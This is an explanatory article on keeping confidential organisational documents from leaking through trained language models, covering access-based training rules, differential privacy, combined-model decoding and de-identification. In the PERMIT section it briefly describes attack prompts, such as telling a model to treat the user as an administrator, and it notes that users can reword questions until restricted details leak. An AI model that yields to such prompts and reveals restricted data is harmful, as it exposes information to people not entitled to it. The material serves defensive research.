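
Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a strict rule for organisations that do want to train. If a company fine-tunes a public base model on a set of internal documents, only people allowed to read every document in the set may use the resulting model.

The rule works for much the same reason as separation between organisations. The model's private training data contains only documents that its users could already open, so it reveals nothing they couldn't have read themselves.

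To choose the documents and users, Bhatt and colleagues draw the company's permissions as a graph, with documents on one side and people on the other. A line joins each document to the people on its access control list. In practice, many entries on these lists are groups, such as all engineers.

A biclique is a set of documents and a set of people in which every document has a line to every person. If A(d) is the access list of document d, then documents D and people E form a biclique when

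E ⊆ A(d) for every document d in D

Each biclique describes a permitted model, which the company trains on the documents in D and offers to the people in E.

### Four documents and four people

Suppose a small company has four documents. Document 1 is open to Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan, document 2 to Alice and Bob, document 3 to Alice, Bob and Carol, and document 4 only to Alice. The rule allows these models:

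| Training documents | Permitted users | People covered | Documents covered | Document-person pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice, Bob, Carol, Dan | 100% | 25% | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 1 and 3 | Alice, Bob, Carol | 75% | 50% | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Alice, Bob | 50% | 75% | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Alice | 25% | 100% | 4 × 1 = 4 |

The company could also train smaller models, such as one on document 3 for Alice and Bob. But it could add document 1 to that model's training data, or Carol to its users, without breaking the rule. It can't add a document or a user to any of the four models in the table without breaking the rule, which is why Bhatt and colleagues call such bicliques maximal.

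Adding a document to the training set can reduce the number of people allowed to use the model, because each user must be allowed to read everything it was trained on. A model trained on all of an organisation's documents may have only one permitted user. For everyone to use it, the training set must be limited to documents that everyone may read, which in many companies means the staff handbook and little about the actual work.

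Counting document-person pairs is one way to balance the two kinds of coverage, but here both models score 6. The company has to decide whether including document 2 matters more than including Carol. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that future versions could give some documents or people more weight. If document 2 is the pricing manual and counts as three ordinary documents, the model for Alice and Bob scores (1 + 3 + 1) × 2 = 10, while the model that includes Carol still scores 6.

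The rule also limits which model an assistant may use when several people are involved. If Alice wants help with a message to Carol, the assistant must use a model that both women may use, such as the one trained on documents 1 and 3. If Alice is writing to a customer, none of the four models is allowed, so the assistant must use a general public model.

### Finding the largest permitted model

If an administrator names the intended users first, choosing the documents is easy because software can go through the archive once and keep every document that all of those users may read. It is hard when nobody has chosen the users, because the software then has to find the combination of users and documents with the most pairs.

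The number of combinations can grow exponentially. Suppose a company has 30 employees, each with one performance review, and everyone may read every review except their own. Each selection of reviews then has a different set of permitted readers, so there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. The best ones use 15 reviews and serve the 15 employees whom those reviews don't cover, which gives 225 review-reader pairs.

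The pattern in this example makes the answer easy to work out, but real access lists may have no such pattern. The general problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Exact search methods exist, but Bhatt and colleagues say they need a lot of computation when many people share access to many documents, as is common in companies.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut, and Microsoft built its first version of Copilot Tuning on it. The software treats each distinct access list as a possible group of users and collects every document the whole group may read. It discards groups with too few users or documents, then keeps the one with the most pairs. In the four-document example, the four access lists produce exactly the four models in the table. If the company required at least three users, the software would choose the model trained on documents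 1 and 3.

The shortcut finds the best answer whenever the users in that answer exactly match some document's access list. Bhatt and colleagues think this is likely in companies, where a fairly small number of groups controls access to a huge number of files. The shortcut is also fast in such companies, since a million documents with 500 distinct access lists require only about 500 million comparisons.

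The shortcut does badly on the performance reviews. Each review's access list contains 29 people, and that review is the only one all 29 may read, so the shortcut finds 29 pairs instead of 225. Few companies have permissions like this, but Bhatt and colleagues give no figures for how much of a real company's archive the shortcut keeps, so it's hard to judge how useful the resulting models are.

### When the access lists are wrong

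The rule guarantees only that the model respects the access lists, which can be wrong. The Pentagon has this problem on a very large scale. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes an Air Force notice that attributes high error rates and frequent over-classification (giving documents more protection than they need) to largely manual procedures.

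Over-classification makes a model less useful, because the rule keeps harmless documents out of its training data. Under-classification is more dangerous. If one document in a thousand has too low a classification, a training set of a million documents includes a thousand that some of the model's users shouldn't see. With retrieval, correcting the documents' permissions would be enough, but it doesn't change a trained model, so the organisation has to withdraw the model from those users or retrain it.

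In October, the Pentagon ordered a small trial of an AI-backed system for managing classification. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that automation could help with wrong classifications but might also produce them faster. If AI assigns the classifications, rules that depend on them can fail when the AI is wrong, even if software enforces those rules perfectly.

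Wallin also pointed out that an adversary can sometimes work out a secret from several declassified pieces. The same could happen inside an organisation. Microsoft's rule assumes that anyone allowed to read each document is also allowed to know what the documents reveal together. A logistics officer, for example, might be allowed to read every fuel delivery record but not to know about the operation the deliveries suggest. The officer could in principle work it out from the records, but a model trained on all of them might make that much easier.

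### Training a model to respect permissions

Strict separation leaves most people with a model trained on only part of the archive. Some researchers have therefore tried to give everyone the same model and make its answers depend on who is asking.

The Permissioned LLMs method (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) is closer to strict separation. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) explain in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* that it groups records that require the same credentials and trains different parameters for each group, using adapters or similar methods. This resembles the per-group adapters of AdapterSwap. Klisura and colleagues say that it captures broad boundaries, such as the one between finance and healthcare, but not the finer roles within each.

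Klisura and colleagues tested whether one model can apply permissions by itself. They gave it a question about a database, a description of the database's tables and a list of the tables and columns the user was allowed to see. The model had to write a database query if the permissions allowed it, and otherwise answer "Access Denied".

They compared three approaches. The first asked a model to check the permissions and write the query in one step. The second had one model write the query and another check it against the permissions. The third fine-tuned a model with LoRA on examples of correct answers and refusals. The researchers used two collections of databases, Spider and the more complex BIRD, and took their fine-tuning examples only from Spider. The table gives error rates calculated from their results:

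| Approach | Forbidden requests allowed, Spider | Forbidden requests allowed, BIRD | Refusals that were wrong, Spider | Refusals that were wrong, BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one step | 29.2% | 23.8% | 8.8% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a second model checking | 13.8% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 7.1% | 19.3% | 6.4% | 43.8% |

Fine-tuning worked best on databases like those in its training examples but did much worse on others. A company that changes its databases or permissions could run into the same problem. All three approaches also became less reliable as permission lists grew longer. With a second model checking, a combined score for accurate refusals, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.90 with short lists to 0.69 with long ones.

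These are small or older models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But a simple program can do this job without mistakes. Klisura and colleagues used one to determine the correct answers by comparing the tables and columns each question needed with the user's permissions. A company's database can make the same check before it runs a query. The company can't check an answer that a model writes from memory this way, because nothing in the answer identifies the training documents behind it.

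### Changing the model's internal state

In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to control how a model uses a document it has already received. Their test used medical-system documents for four kinds of staff, including doctors and accountants, with four levels of permission for each. The model received a document, a question and the user's permission level, and had to leave out any details the user wasn't allowed to see.

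As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states for the same question with and without permission instructions. In Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, just 13 directions out of 3,584 accounted for 80% of the variation in these differences. PERMIT learns a small set of such directions and adjusts the hidden state only along them. If h is the hidden state, the main version computes

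z = Rh

h′ = h + αRᵀ(Wz + b − z)

The grid R picks out the chosen directions, and all permission levels share it. PERMIT trains W and b, which are small sets of numbers, separately for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the change. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

The researchers measured how often an answer contained something the user shouldn't see. They also tested ControlNet, an earlier method that steers hidden states towards a refusal or a safe answer. In some tests of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they used prompts designed to get around the permissions, for example by telling the model to act as if the user were an administrator.

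| Method | Leakage, Qwen2.5 | Leakage, Llama 3.1 | Leakage under attack, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission instructions | 97.0% | 96.8% | Not given |
| Permission instructions in the prompt | 42.2% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| ControlNet | 17.7% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| PERMIT | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Giving the model written instructions about the rules was not enough, and how badly this failed depended on the model. PERMIT did much better, and with Qwen2.5 it also gave more complete and accurate answers. Setting the adjustment strength, α, well above 0.5 made answers worse because the model began to leave out permitted information too.

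Even PERMIT's low rates could produce many leaks in a large organisation. If a hospital's staff made 10,000 requests a day involving restricted details, a rate of 2.5% would mean 250 leaks a day. An employee who wanted a restricted detail could also keep rewording the question until an answer revealed it.

The test measured leaks from documents in the model's input, not from its training data, so it provides little evidence that PERMIT would stop a model trained on secret files from revealing them. PERMIT also would not protect a stolen model, because a thief could run the original parameters without the adjustment.

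### The cost of many models

Strict separation gives a much stronger guarantee, but an organisation may need many models to serve everyone well. Bhatt and colleagues call a separate model for every user prohibitively expensive, though they give no cost estimate.

Adapters are small, so storage needn't be the main obstacle. Training them costs far more than storing them, because each document goes into the training data for the adapter of every person who may read it. If a company has 10,000 employees and a million documents, and each employee may read 100,000 of them, one training pass for all the adapters covers a billion documents, 1,000 times as many as a pass for a single model trained on the whole archive.

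People with identical permissions can share a model, which reduces the cost. The saving depends on how many different sets of permissions there are. In the four-document example, Alice can read everything Bob can, Bob everything Carol can, and Carol everything Dan can. Clearance levels work the same way, so an organisation with three levels and no other restrictions needs only three models. But intelligence agencies also divide secrets by subject, and someone cleared for one subject may not be cleared for another. Each new subject then doubles the number of possible combinations, as each new confidential project does.

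Separate models make it easy to handle changes in what a person may read. If Carol loses access to document 3, the company can immediately stop her from using any model trained on it. Changes to the documents themselves are harder to handle. To delete document 1, the company has to retrain or delete all four models in the table, since all of them were trained on it.

An organisation that switches to a new base model also has to retrain every model it built on the old one. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told Vincent that the department wants several suppliers because the leading model changes so often. If the department had built 20 separate models on Claude for different groups, it would have had to train 20 replacements after its break with Anthropic.

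Splitting the archive also leaves less text for each model. Like a small firm, a small team with its own partition has little text to train on, and its model may memorise much of it. Under Microsoft's rule, memorisation doesn't expose the documents to unauthorised colleagues, but it makes theft of the model more damaging.

### Combining training with retrieval

An organisation can avoid many of these drawbacks by training only on documents that a large group may read and using retrieval for the rest. The small company could train one model on documents 1 and 3 for Alice, Bob and Carol. The assistant would fetch document 2 for Alice or Bob, and document 4 only for Alice. Dan would use a general model that could fetch document 1. Everyone could then use every document they are allowed to read, and the company would have only one model to train.

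This division also suits each method's strengths. Widely shared documents, such as templates and coding standards, are often useful for their style and conventions, while restricted documents are more often useful for particular facts, such as a salary or a source's name.

Learned permissions are more useful when one document contains both permitted and restricted details. A hospital accountant may need the charges in a patient's record but not the diagnosis. If these are in separate fields, software can remove the diagnosis before the model receives the record. If a doctor mixed them in one paragraph, the hospital has to withhold the whole paragraph or rely on something like PERMIT to keep the diagnosis out of the answer. Sun and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for PERMIT and recommend using it alongside existing access controls, not instead of them.

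## Training with a mathematical limit on leakage

Differential privacy limits what a model memorises, whereas strict separation only controls who may use it. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined differential privacy in 2006 as a limit on how much any single record can change the result of a computation, such as a trained model. The limit holds against attacks not yet invented, even if the attacker has every model parameter.

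### What epsilon and delta mean

Take two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. Training uses random numbers, so each data set could produce many different models. A training method A is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including a record in the training data must not make any result more than e^ε times as likely, apart from an allowance δ. A smaller epsilon (ε) means stronger protection. Delta (δ) is roughly the chance that the limit fails, and developers set it very low.

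Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular patient's note was in the training data. Ignoring δ, seeing the model can multiply the attacker's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 7.4 when ε = 2. An attacker who started at even odds can reach at most 7.4 to 1, or 88% certainty. One who started with a probability of 1 in 1,000 can reach at most 0.7%.

| Epsilon | Most the odds can grow | Highest a 50% suspicion can rise | Most training records a test can catch while wrongly flagging 1% of others |
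|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | Practically all |
| 30 | 10 trillion times | Practically 100% | Practically all |

Ilić and colleagues' membership test caught 66.3% of the training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, on a GPT-2 model with ordinary fine-tuning. With ε = 2, no test could catch more than 7.4% at that rate. At ε = 8 or 30, the mathematical guarantee alone rules out very little, although private training may still defeat known attacks.

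### How private training works

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the usual algorithm, DP-SGD, which changes each step of ordinary training:

1. The software picks a random batch of B records. For each record separately, it computes the gradient g, the list of parameter changes that the record calls for.
2. It clips each gradient. If the length of g exceeds a fixed limit C, the software shrinks it to that length: clip(g) = g · min(1, C/|g|).
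3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by B.
4. It updates the parameters with this noisy average, while a program called a privacy accountant works out the total ε spent so far.

Clipping lets one record shift the sum by at most C, and the noise then hides whether it did. Models often memorise unusual records. If C is 1, an unusual record with a gradient of length 50 counts for only a fiftieth of what it would in ordinary training.

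The amount of noise in the sum doesn't depend on batch size, so developers dilute it with huge batches. Google did this with VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters. Its technical report, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues' *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a batch size of about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. That is about 530 million tokens, more than twice the archive of the forty-person law firm. After training on 100,000 such batches, the guarantee was ε ≤ 2, with δ at about one in 9 billion.

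A large data set also helps, because each record then appears in a smaller share of the batches and has fewer chances to affect the model.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee applies to each record, and whoever trains the model decides what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, it was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the guarantee covers each part of a long report but not the report as a whole. The software also counted repeated sequences as separate records.

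According to Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also called *VaultGemma*, in practice the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that appears in many.

A simple rule for groups explains why repetition weakens the protection. Suppose a secret appears in k records, and imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal can change the probability of a given result by a factor of e^ε, so removing all of them can change it by

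e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

With ε = 2 and 100 documents, this factor is e^200, a number with 87 digits. The guarantee for one document therefore gives practically no protection to a secret spread over 100. The allowance δ grows too. With VaultGemma's figures, it passes 1 at 13 sequences, and the inequality then rules out nothing, because no probability can exceed 1. A developer who wanted ε = 2 for all 100 documents together would need ε = 0.02 for each one.

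This is a worst case, and actual leakage can be much smaller. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first half of each passage, the model completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter Google model trained without a mathematical limit on leakage, completed 10.9%. Google's earlier test of VaultGemma, on about a million training passages sampled without regard to repetition, found no memorisation.

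Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they could not confirm that it contained these passages. But in one case the model completed a hash that it could hardly have guessed. Private training seems to have reduced the copying of repeated text by only about 30%.

### Microsoft's objection and the replies

This kind of repetition is the main reason Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft rely on their access rule instead of differential privacy. A company's pay policy, for example, may appear in hundreds of emails, spreadsheets and meeting notes that a particular employee isn't allowed to read. Protecting all these records as a group means either accepting a very large ε or adding so much noise that the model becomes useless. Bhatt and colleagues add that developers often need a large ε even for single records to keep the model useful.

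One option is to apply the guarantee to each person instead of each document. The software can compute a single gradient from all of one person's text before clipping it, so that the guarantee covers all of that text, however many documents it spans. Sinha and McKenna say this is the better choice when the data clearly maps to users, and McKenna and colleagues warn that a per-user guarantee may be necessary.

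Protection per patient would suit a hospital better than protection per note. NYUTron was trained on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients, or roughly 19 notes each. With ε = 2 per note, the group rule gives ε = 38 for a typical patient, which is practically no guarantee. Protection per patient would fix that, but the calculation would then use 387,144 records instead of 7.25 million, so the hospital would need more noise for the same ε. The hospital would also have to decide whose record a note belongs to when the note describes a patient's relatives.

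The approach works much less well for whole projects. A company with 300 projects would have only 300 records, so the noise would obscure most of what the model could learn. Even with unlimited computing power, a strong guarantee for each project would stop the model from learning details found in only one project's files, and those details may be why the company wanted to train it.

Microsoft's objection therefore seems right for leaks between departments, where a whole group of documents usually reveals the secret. It is weaker for leaks about individual patients or customers. Differential privacy can also limit the damage from a stolen model, which the access rule can't do, so an organisation could sensibly use both.

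### The cost of private pre-training

VaultGemma is the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start, and no larger one seems to have replaced it in 2026. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, September 2026) still used it to study private pre-training. Google trained VaultGemma on the same mixture of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, not on any organisation's internal archive.

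| Model | Easy science questions (ARC-E) | Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | General knowledge (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. It chose GPT-2, released in 2019, for the comparison. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but most of it is probably due to the privacy protection.

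VaultGemma also gets more facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues had several models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim against the original article. On AI topics, the originals supported 43% of VaultGemma's claims and 52% of Gemma 3's. On science topics, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, although VaultGemma's training data probably included the originals and GPT-2's could not have.

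The scaling laws that guided VaultGemma's design explain why an organisation can't simply train such a model on its own archive. McKenna and colleagues trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with different amounts of noise, then estimated the best model for a given amount of data, computing power and privacy. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Beyond a certain point, more computing power hardly helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

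One example from McKenna and colleagues has 100 million records of 512 tokens each, or about 51 billion tokens, which is close to the 59 billion of the company with 10,000 staff. With ε = 1, the best model for that data has about 114 million parameters, roughly the size of NYUTron and far below the 3 billion that the ordinary rule gives for the same archive. To train a 1-billion-parameter model well, they suggest using data from a billion people, which no hospital or law firm has, with ε at about 10.

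### Private fine-tuning

An organisation that starts from a public base model needs the guarantee only for its own documents. The model loses much less capability this way than if it were trained privately from scratch, because it learns the language before any noise is added. The base model's own training data stays unprotected, so calling the result "private" would be misleading if the base had memorised other people's details. Google has released its private training software as an open-source library, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use it for fine-tuning on company data.

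The most encouraging result comes from JetBrains, which makes programming tools. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune the company's 4-billion-parameter model, already trained on public code, on internal code. They stopped training the private version after 80,000 examples, at an ε of about 30, while the ordinary version trained on 8 million. On a measure of overlap with the correct code, the original model scored 69.3, the private version 74.8 and the ordinary version 75.3. Private training kept 92% of the improvement from ordinary training on this measure, and 70% and 73% on two others. The AUC for membership inference fell from 0.90 to 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

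At ε = 30, the mathematical limit guarantees very little, so the evidence for that protection comes almost entirely from the test. Grigorenko and colleagues didn't report results for an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 examples, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the noise and how much from the shorter training.

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) compared several values of ε on a 1-billion-parameter model in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*. Their strongest attack used a comparison model trained on similar data. Its AUC, averaged over four fine-tuning methods, was 0.98 to 1.00 without protection, 0.73 to 0.78 at ε = 8 and 0.61 to 0.64 at ε = 0.1. Differential privacy caps the AUC at about 0.525 when ε = 0.1, so the design of the test probably inflated these scores. An attack that could compare the model only with its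 public base averaged 0.51 to 0.55 at ε = 8, little better than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

At ε = 8, the strongest attack also did somewhat better on text that resembled the base model's training data than on unfamiliar text. A firm whose documents closely resemble public ones may therefore get less protection from the same ε.

Private fine-tuning is much worse at teaching a model new facts. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, whose original training data contained nothing from after 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including some about newer AI products. When the model then wrote about AI topics, the share of its claims that the articles supported was:

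- 32.9% before fine-tuning
- 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning
- 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16
- 31.6% after private fine-tuning with ε = 8

At ε = 8, the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics, and it wrote false statements rather than leaving out what it hadn't learned. Noise in training seems to spread the model's predictions over more tokens, including wrong ones. A firm could easily miss these errors, because on science topics the privately trained models often got fewer facts right despite having better perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text.

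In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ordinary training, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. With ε of 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts. A larger model might need fewer repetitions, but private fine-tuning looks far more promising for teaching a model a firm's coding habits or house style than its client list.

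### Combining models trained on different partitions

Private training protects a model's parameters, but *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that users of a deployed model see only its outputs. Another kind of guarantee applies in that situation, and Segal, Elovici and Shabtai (2026) improved it in *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*. The organisation splits its fine-tuning data into two parts and trains a model on each. It then generates every answer using both models together, in a way that suppresses text that only one of them has learned.

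Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the two models give to the next token y. The simplest way to combine them is to take the smaller one:

r(y) = min(p(y), q(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of these smaller values over all tokens, so that the results add up to 1. The combined probability can then never exceed 1/Z times what either model gives.

Suppose the first model has memorised a ten-digit account number that the second has never seen. For each digit, the first model gives the right digit a 91% probability and each of the other nine 1%, while the second gives all ten 10%. Z is then 0.10 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.19, and the combined model gives the right digit a probability of 0.10/0.19, or 53%. It would produce the whole number about once in 600 attempts, compared with once in 10 billion for pure guessing.

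The simple minimum fails here because one memorised digit lowers the first model's probabilities for all the others. Segal and colleagues therefore divide each probability by the model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all tokens, before taking the minimum. In the example, the right digit then has a probability of only 15%, and the whole number appears about once in 190 million attempts. They also keep only the ten tokens where fine-tuning changed each model's predictions most, and reset the rest to match the base model.

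They tested this mainly on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with 3,000 examples per partition. In most tests they trained for 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation.

| Test | One fine-tuned model | Simple minimum | Full method | One fine-tuned model, on text it never saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented ten-digit ID numbers recovered in full | 73% | 15% | Under 0.1% | Practically none |
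| Exposure of planted word strings | 28 bits | 8.8 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |
| Next tokens recovered from training abstracts | 84% | 69% | 46% | 38% |

On new text, the full method predicted the next token at least as well as a single model. On mathematics abstracts, its accuracy was 50%, compared with 47% for the single model. But the single model was trained on only one of the partitions, and the main results don't include the fairer comparison with one model trained on all 6,000 examples. The 46% in the last row means some leakage remains.

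The mathematical limit is tighter too, but it implies a limit on extraction only under further assumptions, which Segal and colleagues support partly with experiments. It also covers only the models' combined output, so a thief who copies both models can run the first one alone and recover whatever it memorised. Differential privacy would still apply in that case.

### When both partitions contain the secret

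The guarantee holds only if at least one of the two models has never trained on the sensitive text or anything equivalent to it. If both have memorised the account number and give the right digit a probability of 91%, the smaller value is also 91%, so combining the models does not protect the number.

Ordinary archives easily break this condition. If an organisation assigns documents to the two partitions at random, two copies of a price list have a 50% chance of landing in different partitions. Twenty forwarded copies have about a 1 in 524,000 chance of all landing in the same one. Software can put exact copies in the same partition, but it may miss paraphrases.

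Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar examples in the same partition. They also cite earlier experiments in which related methods kept comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped. That is encouraging for occasional duplicates, but the proof doesn't cover it.

Grouping documents also partly answers Microsoft's objection. If all of a project's files go into one partition, and nothing in the other partition repeats them, the guarantee covers the project whether it has one document or a thousand. But the two partitions must resemble each other, because the combined model works well only where its parts mostly agree. An organisation that put its lawyers' files in one partition and its engineers' files in the other would probably get a model that does poorly on both. Even with a good split, the combined model suppresses a project's details for everyone, including the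 project's own team, who would have to look them up through retrieval.

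## How anonymising or altering the data changes the trained model

An organisation can also alter its documents before training so that the model never receives some of their contents. De-identification, for example, removes or replaces names and other identifying details. A hospital might delete patients' names from its notes, and a manufacturer might replace its engineers' names with invented ones. Unlike differential privacy, de-identification needs no change to the training method. But the model learns from the altered text as if it were real, so it misses whatever the organisation removed and may learn patterns that the alteration introduced.

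### One note under six treatments

Suppose a manufacturer's archive contains this note:

"On 3 March, Maria Lindqvist told Tom Hale to cure the K7 seals in Leeds at 140°C, because the batch he cured at 155°C had cracked. Lindqvist approved the new setting on 10 March."

| Treatment | The note afterwards |
|---|---|
| Names deleted | On 3 March, told to cure the K7 seals in Leeds at 140°C, because the batch he cured at 155°C had cracked. Approved the new setting on 10 March. |
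| Placeholder tags | On DATE-1, PERSON-1 told PERSON-2 to cure the K7 seals in PLACE-1 at 140°C, because the batch he cured at 155°C had cracked. PERSON-1 approved the new setting on DATE-2. |
| Consistent false names | On 12 March, Anna Price told Paul Reed to cure the K7 seals in Hull at 140°C, because the batch he cured at 155°C had cracked. Price approved the new setting on 19 March. |
| Generalised details | In early spring, a manager told a technician in northern England to cure some seals at a lower temperature, because an earlier batch had cracked. The manager later approved the new setting. |
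| Paraphrase by a model | The Leeds team found that K7 seals crack when cured at 155°C and lowered the temperature to 140°C. A manager signed off the change a week later. |
| Fully synthetic text | On 8 June, Priya Nair asked Owen Clarke to cure the R2 gaskets in Derby at 120°C, after a batch cured at 135°C had split. She approved the change two days later. |

Deleting names stops a model from learning that Lindqvist sets the curing temperatures, or that engineers should ask her about K7 seals. If the software deletes the subjects of thousands of sentences, the model may also learn to write sentences without subjects. Some organisations instead delete every sentence that contains an identifying detail. This keeps the remaining sentences grammatical, but both sentences of this note contain such a detail, so the temperature would be deleted too.

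Placeholder tags preserve a sentence's grammar, and numbered tags also show who did what within a note. But PERSON-1 may be somebody else in the next note, so the model can't connect two notes about the same person. It also learns that tags are a normal part of the firm's writing. For *Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025), Landes, Chaise and colleagues trained models on two million notes from Beth Israel hospital in Boston, in which tags make up about 6% of the text. When a 355-million-parameter model had to fill the gap after "Dr.", it produced an asterisk, which is part of the tags. A copy trained on the same notes with realistic names in place of the tags produced "Jones". *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025) describes a possible remedy, in which the training software ignores identifiers when it computes the error and so never trains the model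 to predict them.

Text with false names reads like the original. If the software always replaces Lindqvist with the same invented name, Anna Price, and shifts all dates by the same nine days, it preserves the links between notes and the week between the instruction and the approval. However, the software needs a table of real and false names, or a secret key, and anyone who obtains it can reverse the change. The model also learns that Anna Price approved a setting in Hull. If the firm really employs an Anna Price, the model may attribute Lindqvist's decisions to her.

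Replacing details carelessly can do more damage. Landes and colleagues filled in missing ages with random numbers from 1 to 110 and missing dates with random dates from 2010 to 2022. A model trained on such notes could wrongly learn that dementia is common in ten-year-olds. Their test would not have revealed this because it only had the models find identifying details.

Generalising the details removes the temperature, the most useful fact in the note. Only the idea that cooler curing prevents cracks remains, and the model may apply it to materials where it is wrong.

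Paraphrasing keeps the temperature but loses the engineers' way of writing. In this example, it also omits who told whom and turns one cracked batch into a general rule about K7 seals. A model trained on the paraphrase may state that rule more firmly than the evidence allows. Paraphrasing also doesn't protect a secret, and rewriting a fact in several forms may make it easier to learn, since the Beijing heating company's model learned far more from question-and-answer pairs than from raw documents. The paraphrased text may also carry hidden traits of the model that wrote it.

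The model can learn from the synthetic note what such notes look like and that a failed batch leads to a new setting and an approval. It can't learn anything about K7 seals, and it learns a curing temperature for a gasket that doesn't exist.

### Tasks in which names hardly matter

In *Downstream Task Performance of BERT Models Pre-Trained Using Automatically De-Identified Clinical Data*, Vakili, Lamproudis and colleagues (2022) at Stockholm University used real hospital records to test how anonymising the data changes a model. The records were 17.9 gigabytes of notes, roughly 2.8 billion words, from the city's Karolinska hospital. The researchers compared three versions of a Swedish model that fills in missing words. All three started from the same base model, trained on public text such as newspapers and Wikipedia, and were then trained further on the hospital's notes.

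One version used the unaltered notes. For another, software replaced the identifying details it found with realistic false ones. For the last, it deleted every sentence in which it found such a detail, which removed 14% of the sentences and about 19% of the data.

The researchers then fine-tuned each version on six tasks, using unaltered notes. They measured the results by F1, a score that falls when a model misses items or flags wrong ones and reaches 1 when it does neither.

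| Task | Base model | Real notes | False details | Sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning diagnosis codes | 0.799 | 0.833 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| Finding diagnoses, findings, drugs and body parts | 0.803 | 0.858 | 0.861 | 0.854 |
| Judging how certain a note's diagnosis is | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| Finding diagnoses and marking how certain each is | 0.630 | 0.682 | 0.684 | 0.672 |
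| Recognising harm caused by drugs | 0.183 | 0.199 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Finding names and other identifying details | 0.910 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.929 |

On most tasks, training on the altered notes helped almost as much as training on the real ones. The small differences in favour of false details are probably due to chance, since the researchers trained only one model per treatment. Removing sentences noticeably worsened performance only on the task of finding identifying details, which is unsurprising because it removed the examples.

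The researchers in that experiment altered only the text for continued pre-training. Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis also altered the fine-tuning examples in *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models* (2024). They trained 300 models on five tasks and made 150 comparisons, of which 126 showed no statistically significant difference. In 11 of the other 24, fine-tuning on real examples beat fine-tuning on altered ones. The largest drop was in finding diagnoses and marking their certainty. Altering only the fine-tuning examples for that task lowered F1 from 0.686 to 0.639 with the weaker of two de-identification tools and to 0.668 with the stronger. But no model trained on altered text at both stages did significantly worse than one trained on real text throughout. With 150 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, seven or eight would look significant by chance.

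These results make sense because a diagnosis depends on symptoms and test results, and rarely on the patient's name. An earlier Swedish study found that de-identification affected only about 1% of the medical terms in its notes. Most of the affected terms overlapped with names of people or clinics.

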